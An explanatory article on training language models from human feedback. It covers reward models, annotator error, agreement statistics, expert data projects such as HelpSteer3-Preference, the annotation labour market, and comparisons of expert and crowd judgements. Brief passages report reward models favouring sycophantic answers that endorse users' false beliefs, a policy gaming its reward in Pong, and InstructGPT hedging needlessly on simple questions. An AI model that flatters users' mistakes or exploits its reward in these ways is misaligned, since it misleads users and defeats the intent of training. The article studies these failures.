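# Training AI on expert human feedback, and whether a model can surpass the people who train it

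## How human feedback trains a model, and where annotators limit it

Methods for training on human feedback change how an AI model behaves by having people judge what it produces. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge, but a model with no further training tends to continue a question rather than answer it, and it reproduces common misconceptions along with facts. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers and to compare, correct and grade outputs, then train the model further on the results.

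Anyone who does this work is an annotator. A crowd worker is an annotator who does general tasks that require no training in the subject being judged. A domain expert has a degree, licence or professional experience in that subject. Developers hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists because an answer in their fields can be well written but wrong, and its tone gives little warning of the error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models express doubt, reports that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedging, and that hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

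Even if experts give better labels, training on those labels may not produce a better model, because an annotator's judgement reaches the model only through several fitting steps, and each step can lose or distort it.

### Imitation and comparison

In the simplest method, an annotator writes a good answer to a prompt, called a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each successive word of that answer. This works well for teaching a model the general form of a helpful reply. However, somebody must be able to write the answer, and the model also copies the writer's mistakes.

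A preference comparison takes less work, because the annotator only sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a core intuition behind this approach, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by repeatedly picking the better of two clips, each a second or two long. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, and nobody had to work out how to move the robot's joints. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores.

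But a comparison carries little information. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some developers let annotators record how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but then keep only which answer the annotator preferred for training.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their version is still the usual teaching example.

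1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. This gave a reasonable starting model.
2. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the team sampled between four and nine outputs and had a contractor rank them. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score.
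4. The model in training, known as the policy, then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. No human looked at these. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

Annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

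In the last step, the policy learns to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β (beta) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those the annotators compared, so without the penalty the policy can drift to outputs where its scores are unreliable. The policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Christiano and colleagues saw a failure of this sort when they stopped collecting comparisons early in training. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current outputs is the other defence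 against such failures.

Direct preference optimization omits the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective can be rewritten so that the policy trains directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The training signal still comes from annotators' choices, so their errors affect the policy with or without a reward model.

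### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, the formula predicts that 73% will prefer A, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

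Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. For a single pair of answers, A and B, if a share p of annotators prefers A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference, whether or not A is correct.

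Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and they are not. Answer A says fluently and without qualification that they are safe, while answer B correctly says they aren't, with some hedging. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85 in favour of A. With only ten comparisons, B wins a majority by chance about 5% of the time. With a hundred it almost never does, and with a million the fitted gap lies within a hundredth of 0.85. The learned reward favours the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

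Optimisation can then amplify the annotators' errors. Under the penalised objective, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the ideal policy with β = 1 gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, the same share as the annotators. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it does so 97% of the time.

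The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels, fact-checking and retrieval of sources as responses to annotators who prefer fluent wrong answers. But expert labels correct the preference a model learns only if they shift the majority. If 70% of eighty crowd workers prefer a wrong answer, A, and only 10% of twenty doctors do, 58% of the combined pool still prefers A. The model still learns the wrong preference unless the developer gives the doctors' labels more weight.

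*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the outputs were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and that overall preference scores under-represented factual errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a related fault, agreement with a user's false belief. They added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 answers that endorsed each mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the rate of endorsement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. Because the experiment measured finished reward models, it does not trace the bias to particular annotators. Reward models also introduce errors of their own. *Flattery,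 Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations designed to isolate superficial features.

The claim about the wrong sign holds for a single pair that the reward model fits exactly, but it may not hold on average over many pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can match the preferences, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds, which can differ from the majority. If wrong answers win nine pairs with 60% of the vote each and lose a tenth with 1%, right answers score higher on average, because the tenth pair's log-odds outweigh those of the other nine combined. A real reward model also fits all its pairs jointly, so judgements on other questions can raise or lower a score.

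### Random and systematic error

Pooling annotators' answers reduces random errors but can make systematic ones worse. Random errors vary from annotator to annotator, as when one misreads a word and another clicks the wrong button. If each annotator picks the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Systematic errors are shared by many annotators. If a misleading question lowers each annotator's accuracy to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

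Random and systematic errors also affect a reward model differently. Christiano and colleagues assumed, when fitting their reward model, that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. If annotators do so, a model fitted without that assumption would estimate a true score gap of 2 as about 1.7, which is too small but has the right sign. By contrast, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn errors that push in one direction, on particular kinds of prompt, and among annotators who share working conditions.

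Shared instructions can also create a systematic error. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward epistemic humility, and InstructGPT then hedged too much on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that the instruction was partly responsible. Hiring more annotators under the same instructions would not have removed the error. Experts can also share a mistake if they learned a subject from the same textbooks.

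### What agreement statistics measure

Developers often have no answer key, so they check annotators against one another. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two annotators who sort items into categories. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With chance agreement at 50%, observed agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If two annotators each mark 90% of outputs "safe", they will agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators.

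Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so that ratings of 1 and 5 count as further apart than ratings of 4 and 5.

The intraclass correlation, used for numerical ratings, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between annotators and noise. Published values need some care because some describe one annotator's ratings and others describe the average of several. If the value is 0.5 for a single annotator, it is 0.8 for the average of four, even though the individual annotators are no better.

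None of these statistics measures correctness. Annotators who all accept the same fluent mistake can reach a kappa of 1. Low agreement may mean that somebody is wrong, as when two pharmacists disagree about a dose, or only that preferences differ, as when two readers disagree about a poem. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators are reporting on a fact or applying the developer's own standard, but not when their job is to represent the varied preferences of a population.

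### Three ways to surpass an annotator

People who say that a model has gone "beyond its annotators" can mean quite different things, and the evidence needed differs in each case.

The claim that a model surpasses its trainers may mean that it does the task better than the annotator could, as with the backflipping robot. This is possible because the annotator only has to recognise the better of two attempts, and repeated selection can improve the policy beyond what the annotator could do. Comparing the model's output with the annotator's own work tests this claim.

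A different claim is that the model judges other people's answers correctly more often than an annotator does. A reward model might achieve this by averaging out the random errors of many annotators. Testing the claim requires gold labels, which are treated as correct because they come from a known answer or from the best available judgement. Agreement with annotators is not enough. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their training annotators' preferences 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those annotators agreed with each other. This shows that the models imitated the annotators' opinions well, but not how often those opinions were correct.

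The hardest claim to support is that a model is right where even the best annotators are wrong. Pooling annotators' votes cannot correct an error they share, so the correct answer has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge the model acquired in pretraining or a reward that does not depend on human opinion. Shapira and colleagues give proof checkers and unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as intended) as examples of rewards that can track correctness directly. If expert opinion also supplies the gold labels used to evaluate the model, every case in which the model is right and the experts are wrong counts as an error by the model.

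## How expert feedback is recruited, collected and checked

Collecting human feedback is one of the least public parts of building a language model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Suppliers' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. Many smaller teams can't afford to buy it, so they use AI-generated feedback or someone else's reward model instead. The largest recent exceptions to this lack of public data are the HelpSteer datasets, which the chip company NVIDIA has released for anyone to use.

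Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. The developer and the supplier first agree on detailed instructions, and the supplier then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, because the early batches serve partly to calibrate the instructions. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Preference comparisons work best when annotators judge outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers can't just stockpile them. Developers also have to book annotators weeks ahead in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

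### Collecting HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA gathered 40,476 preference comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Two suppliers, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge STEM prompts, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual prompts. The general subset had no special requirement. For the original HelpSteer dataset, annotators had to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could join.

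The prompts came from two public collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers sampled them to cover a range of topics, difficulty levels and languages, then had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each one. They told annotators to skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. HelpSteer3-Preference is a good example of how to organise expert feedback, but because of these exclusions it can't show how doctors or lawyers judge advice in their own fields.

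Before comparing the two answers, an annotator rated each one separately for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They explained each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other answer. They then chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified it in 10 to 50 words. The scale had no zero, so annotators had to prefer one answer unless they marked both as invalid. They could use a search engine to check facts but were not allowed to use language models.

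Written reasons make a judgement easier to review. If an engineer says they prefer a program because it handles empty input, a reviewer can run it on empty input to check. A score of "+2" alone gives the reviewer no specific claim to test. Some projects also ask annotators to correct the answer, mark each step of its reasoning or write a rubric for grading it.

### Filtering and agreement

Three to five people judged each sample independently. Wang and colleagues dropped every sample that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. From each remaining sample, they kept the three labels that agreed most closely. They dropped the sample if these labels were more than 2 points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. Samples with a rounded average of zero stayed in the public release, but they did not train reward models on them.

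Suppose five engineers rate a pair of programs +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3. The rule keeps the three positive labels and records a preference of +2 for the second program. This works well if the two dissenters were careless. But if they noticed a bug that the others missed, the rule has discarded the only correct labels, and the final score doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

Filtering also makes the agreement figure hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. They measured it after removing the outlying labels and the disputed samples, and they name this filtering as one reason for the high value. If three people rated every sample by rolling a die, and the researchers dropped each sample with ratings more than 2 points apart, about 28% of the samples would remain, with a weighted kappa of roughly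 0.8. The HelpSteer3 annotators were surely not guessing, but the kappa of 0.89 doesn't measure how often they agreed before the filtering.

### What the reward models show about expertise

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the data, starting from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from pairs that can differ by a single word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The new reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.1% and 64.3% for the best reward models in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

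These two scores belong to different models. The one that reached 82.4% on RM-Bench learned only from the multilingual subset, while the one that reached 73.7% on JudgeBench learned from the general, STEM and code subsets together. A model trained on all four subsets did worse than either on its better benchmark, with 78.5% and 68.9%. The researchers also trained a reward model on each subset alone:

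| Subset | Samples | Weighted kappa after filtering | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

These results don't isolate the effect of expertise. The STEM model did slightly better than the general model on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other, with about a quarter as many samples. Each label from someone with a relevant degree may be more useful, but the prompts also differed, and the general model might have done nearly as well with far fewer samples. The model with the highest score on RM-Bench was trained on labels from annotators who needed fluency in a language, not a qualification in the subject. To test expertise directly, researchers would have to get people with and without the qualification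 to label the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each set of labels.

Experts who follow their instructions can still produce labels that are poorly suited to a particular use. The code-only model's annotators had professional experience, but the model scored just 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would give about 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because they had asked annotators to reward readable comments and good style as well as correct code, whereas the benchmark counts only correctness.

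A higher benchmark score for a reward model did not reliably lead to a better trained model either. The researchers used three reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further, then tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The starting model scored 62.4. Training with the reward model that led on JudgeBench raised this to 87.0, but training with the RM-Bench leader raised it only to 69.8. An older reward model, which had scored lower than both on each benchmark, raised it to 80.7. Part of the largest gain may reflect style, because answer length strongly affected the JudgeBench leader's judgments. It picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer.

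### Dividing the work between people and models

HelpSteer3-Preference required at least three people to annotate each sample, which would be very expensive for tens of millions of comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had models do most of the labelling, guided by human judgement. They started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from existing public datasets, and trained their reward models on 26 million of them.

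In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol to produce gold labels, while language models produced a larger set of "silver" labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it against the gold ones. They then looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs, retrieving more for those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. They retrieved up to eight if it gave the human-preferred answer a probability of 50% or less, up to four at 60%, and only one at 90%. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled cases in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combined their votes. They repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

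The second stage was automated. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified data helped determine which of the remaining pairs to keep and which to send to language models for a new label.

Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. They report that both the human labels and the annotation protocol contributed to the results. However, an error shared by the human checkers could spread widely, because each gold label can serve as an example for many silver ones. Models that had learned the same error would probably not catch it in a later check.

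The two projects also define a human label differently. Skywork's annotators could consult search engines and language models, and for code they had a language model run the program and check the result. The protocol made the person responsible for the final judgement and prohibited relying entirely on a model. HelpSteer3-Preference did not allow its annotators any of this help.

### Giving annotators feedback on their work

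Besides selecting good annotators and good labels, a project can help its annotators improve. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and they corrected its answers and its choice of passages. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers directly and got quick personal replies. Forty external annotators worked for a supplier, and all questions and feedback went through its representative, whom the researchers met weekly.

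In a pilot, the internal and external annotators produced similar work, and the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy. Afterwards, the internal group's conversations grew to an average of 7.6 turns, with 7.0 edited chatbot answers and 17.1 distinct relevant passages. The external group's conversations averaged 4.2 turns, 3.0 edited answers and 7.3 passages, even after their supplier had rejected 309 of 800 conversations. In the final review, reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's.

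These results fit the idea that direct feedback helps, but they don't establish it. The internal annotators were paid by the hour, while the external ones were paid only for accepted conversations and so had a reason to work faster. Most external annotators reported spending less than 45 minutes on a conversation, while all the internal ones reported at least 45. The internal annotators were also more experienced, and they did the final review, including that of their own group's work. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study.

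Their survey offers some evidence that annotators with background knowledge still need clear instruction. All seven internal annotators described the steps of the task in the intended order, while some external annotators who rated their knowledge of the technology highly got the order wrong. The researchers also used the internal group's feedback to refine the guidelines and training videos for the external annotators, because the internal annotators had directly raised many of the problems that appeared in the external group's early work.

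### The expert-data business in 2026

A large industry now supplies this labour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that supply coders, lawyers, investment bankers, journalists and other professionals to AI developers. Many of the workers have lost jobs or can't find enough work in their own fields. Others have full-time jobs or have just finished an advanced degree.

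Advertised pay is high. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) gives $250 an hour for a dermatologist. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

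The network a supplier claims can be far larger than the number of people working for it at any one time. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and claimed a network of more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, a payroll figure that comes from the company. This averages about $133 each, less than an hour's pay at the advertised rate for a physicist. Either most contractors work only briefly on a given day, or typical rates are well below the ones that attract attention.

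Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge. Longreads describes the feature as documenting low-paid and precarious work. Some workers wrote prompts and ideal answers, or rubrics for grading answers. Others searched for requests that would make a model fail, which can take hours of trial and error. Teams of consultants or lawyers invented companies, with emails, slide decks and financial forecasts, so that models could practise office work in them.

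Recruitment at Mercor could begin with a video interview by an AI, followed by a background check and the installation of monitoring software. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and gave projects code names. Workers who discovered the client's identity were not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Secrecy protects a developer's plans, but it also means annotators may not know what their labels are for, and outsiders can't easily check how a supplier obtained them.

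The work could also stop without warning. One woman's first project paused two days after she started, and the company cancelled it within the week. On another project, Mercor removed thousands of people who had been earning $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said projects became more demanding over time, with tighter time limits and lower pay. His interviews can't show how common these experiences are, since people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

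### How working conditions could affect the labels

The clearest evidence concerns contractors' use of banned AI tools. Suppliers say that monitoring software lets them record hours accurately and catch contractors who use AI, and The Lowdown Blog reports that suppliers have caught some. One worker told Dzieza that her time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots to help her write a prompt that they could not answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and told it to make the text sound more human.

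These cases show that AI use happens and can be hard to detect, but they don't show how often it happens. Preference comparisons may be even harder to check for AI use than written prompts, because the annotator submits little more than a number. Asking for a short justification helps less than it once did, since a chatbot can write that too.

The reports describe working conditions but not the accuracy of the labels, so any effect on the labels is conjecture. An annotator short of time may skip slow steps, such as running the code or looking up a drug interaction, and judge an answer by how confident it sounds. If everyone on a project faces the same deadline, this becomes a systematic error. IBM's external annotators worked faster and had more conversations rejected, but they also differed in pay and experience, so the rejections can't be attributed to speed alone.

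Job insecurity could have a similar effect. People who fear losing their place on a project may choose the label they think a reviewer expects and keep quiet about a flaw in the instructions, though the same fear might make some of them more careful.

Annotators who secretly use AI could also make a dataset look more reliable while making it worse. Suppose three annotators each independently pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, and the majority is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose two of them copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time. Average agreement rises to 79%, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the two copied labels always outvote the third. A filter that keeps the labels in closest agreement would favour the copies. If the chatbot were much more accurate than the annotators, copying it could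 improve the labels, but the developer would unknowingly be paying expert rates for chatbot output.

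## How expert and crowd judgements compare

Experts cost far more than crowd workers, so it matters how much their labels for the same outputs differ. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support.

### Judging empathy

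The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own rating questions, 21 across the four, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. Three experts answered the questions independently, giving 1,050 ratings each. Crowd ratings already existed for three of the datasets, and the researchers recruited 150 people online to rate the fourth. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions.

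Pairs of experts agreed with a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Agreement with the experts' median rating was only 0.33 for the crowd's average rating, compared with 0.60 for Gemini. The paper's discussion section gives the crowd's figure as 0.20, but the values in its results table have a median of 0.33.

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which is a systematic error by the experts' standard. In one dataset, the experts found the supporter dismissive in some conversations, and in 48% of these at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. For example, one supporter replied that everybody wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone, but one crowd worker called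 it validating. No two experts ever disagreed in this way.

The three experts who set that standard also co-wrote the paper. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Their agreement may partly reflect this shared background, and other specialists might have rated the conversations differently. However, Kumar and colleagues consider 0.58 conservative, because researchers in this field normally practise with a shared coding scheme until they agree well enough, and these experts did not.

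The result also makes Gemini look a little better than it should. The figure of 0.58 compares one expert with another, while 0.60 compares Gemini with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than any one expert's rating. Gemini's prompt also included a written account of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores for each dataset, whereas the crowd workers had at most some examples or an hour of training. Still, the crowd was compared with the same expert median, so noise in the experts' ratings can't explain why Gemini came so much closer to it.

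### Errors that readers overlook

Expert and crowd judgements tend to differ widely when an output reads well but contains errors that take knowledge or effort to find. Translation is an example, because a fluent sentence can misstate the original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators and crowd workers to rate the same translations from 0 to 6. Each text had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

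| Average rating | Professional translators | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human translations | 4.32 to 5.16 | 5.04 to 5.31 |
| English to German, best machine translation | 3.95 | 5.11 |
| Chinese to English, human translations | 4.29 and 4.34 | 5.03 and 5.09 |
| Chinese to English, best machine translation | 4.03 | 5.11 |

The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers scored almost every translation at about 5. In Chinese to English, they ranked a machine first and one of the human translators seventh. They also ranked a German version that linguists had deliberately paraphrased fifth, while the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

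Three professionals rated each segment of text, but only one crowd worker did. This difference matters for judgements of single sentences, but much less for averages over 1,418 segments of German or 2,000 of English. Extra raters would make the crowd's averages more precise, but wouldn't lower a machine's score from 5.1 to 4. However, the crowd's ranking of systems that are a few hundredths of a point apart could easily be due to chance.

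A separate group of six professionals marked every error they found and classed it as major or minor. Their scores ranked the systems almost exactly as the first group of professionals had. Many automatic measures of translation quality also agreed with these scores better than the ratings from the original 2020 translation contest did. Crowd workers supplied the contest's Chinese-to-English ratings, and a mix of researchers and translators supplied the English-to-German ones.

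Crowd ratings may have been good enough for earlier systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older translation systems, and that their findings may not carry over to better ones. As systems improve, the obvious mistakes disappear first, leaving those that untrained readers are most likely to miss. The same concern applies to any earlier finding that crowd workers can judge a language model's answers.

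The translation study relied on other professionals for its standard of quality. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had a firmer standard because Wu and Aji planted the errors themselves. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that require no specialist knowledge, varying the length, the language mistakes and the factual errors. 377 American crowd workers compared 5,280 pairs of answers, and 20 "experts" compared a sample of 200. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no particular knowledge of the topics. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with a starting value of 1,000.

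| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |

The crowd workers rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one. Under the Elo formula, their ratings predict that the long answer would win 58% of such comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, while the experts' ratings predict that the correct answer would win 69%. The major errors were obvious, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

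Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, which should have drawn the raters' attention to the facts. On accuracy, the experts rated short correct answers 253 points above short answers with major errors, but the crowd workers rated them only 8 points higher. But even the experts preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one. Their ratings are also noisy, because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

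### Professionals outside their speciality

Experienced professionals can miss errors too. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of programs to 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Automated tests, a count of processor instructions and a security analyser had already established which program was correct, faster or more secure. Three developers judged each pair, taking an average of 7.8 minutes each, and the researchers used the majority view.

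The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security, where guessing would give 50%. The security score was low because they judged 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. When the developers did pick a program as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time, so their main problem was failing to notice a difference. Even so, none of them reported low confidence in their security judgements. The researchers suggest that generalist programmers may lack the specialised knowledge that security requires.

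This study had no lay group, so it can't show how much professional experience helped. It did include language models. The best of them in 2024 scored 68.9% on correctness, well below the developers, but 99.5% on security.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If hired to label such code, they would approve about half of the incorrect assertions.

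### Specialist facts

Skilled non-experts with time and a search engine did much worse than experts on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions whose flaws they recognised afterwards.

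With four options, random guessing gives 25% on average. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%, a much larger gap than the one between their raw percentages.

GPQA shows how large the gap can get rather than its usual size, because it was designed to have questions that outsiders could not look up. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers often use to test models, is even less typical. It contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the gap is partly due to how the questions were selected. The participants also had to find the right answer themselves, whereas an annotator may only have to recognise the better of two. But an annotator who can't answer a question even after half an hour of research can judge the answers by little except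 how convincing they sound.

### Fluency, tone and ordinary usefulness

In the data of Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers agreed with the experts' median rating on four questions at least as closely as a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. Three of these asked whether the supporter's reply was easy to understand, whether it was relevant, and whether it expressed warmth or concern, which a reader can judge from the text alone. On warmth, the crowd's agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.35 to 0.56 between pairs of experts. The fourth asked whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. The crowd's kappa was only 0.37 on this question, and it matched the experts mainly because they agreed so little with each other (median 0.29). The crowd did much worse than the experts when asked whether a reply would make the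 other person feel understood, with a kappa of 0.20 against 0.60.

The best-known check of public votes on chatbots comes from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where visitors enter prompts and compare two models' answers. The researchers gave a sample of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models to Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts. The students were told to check facts carefully with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each contest. Visitors agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the public votes are of decent quality, and attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

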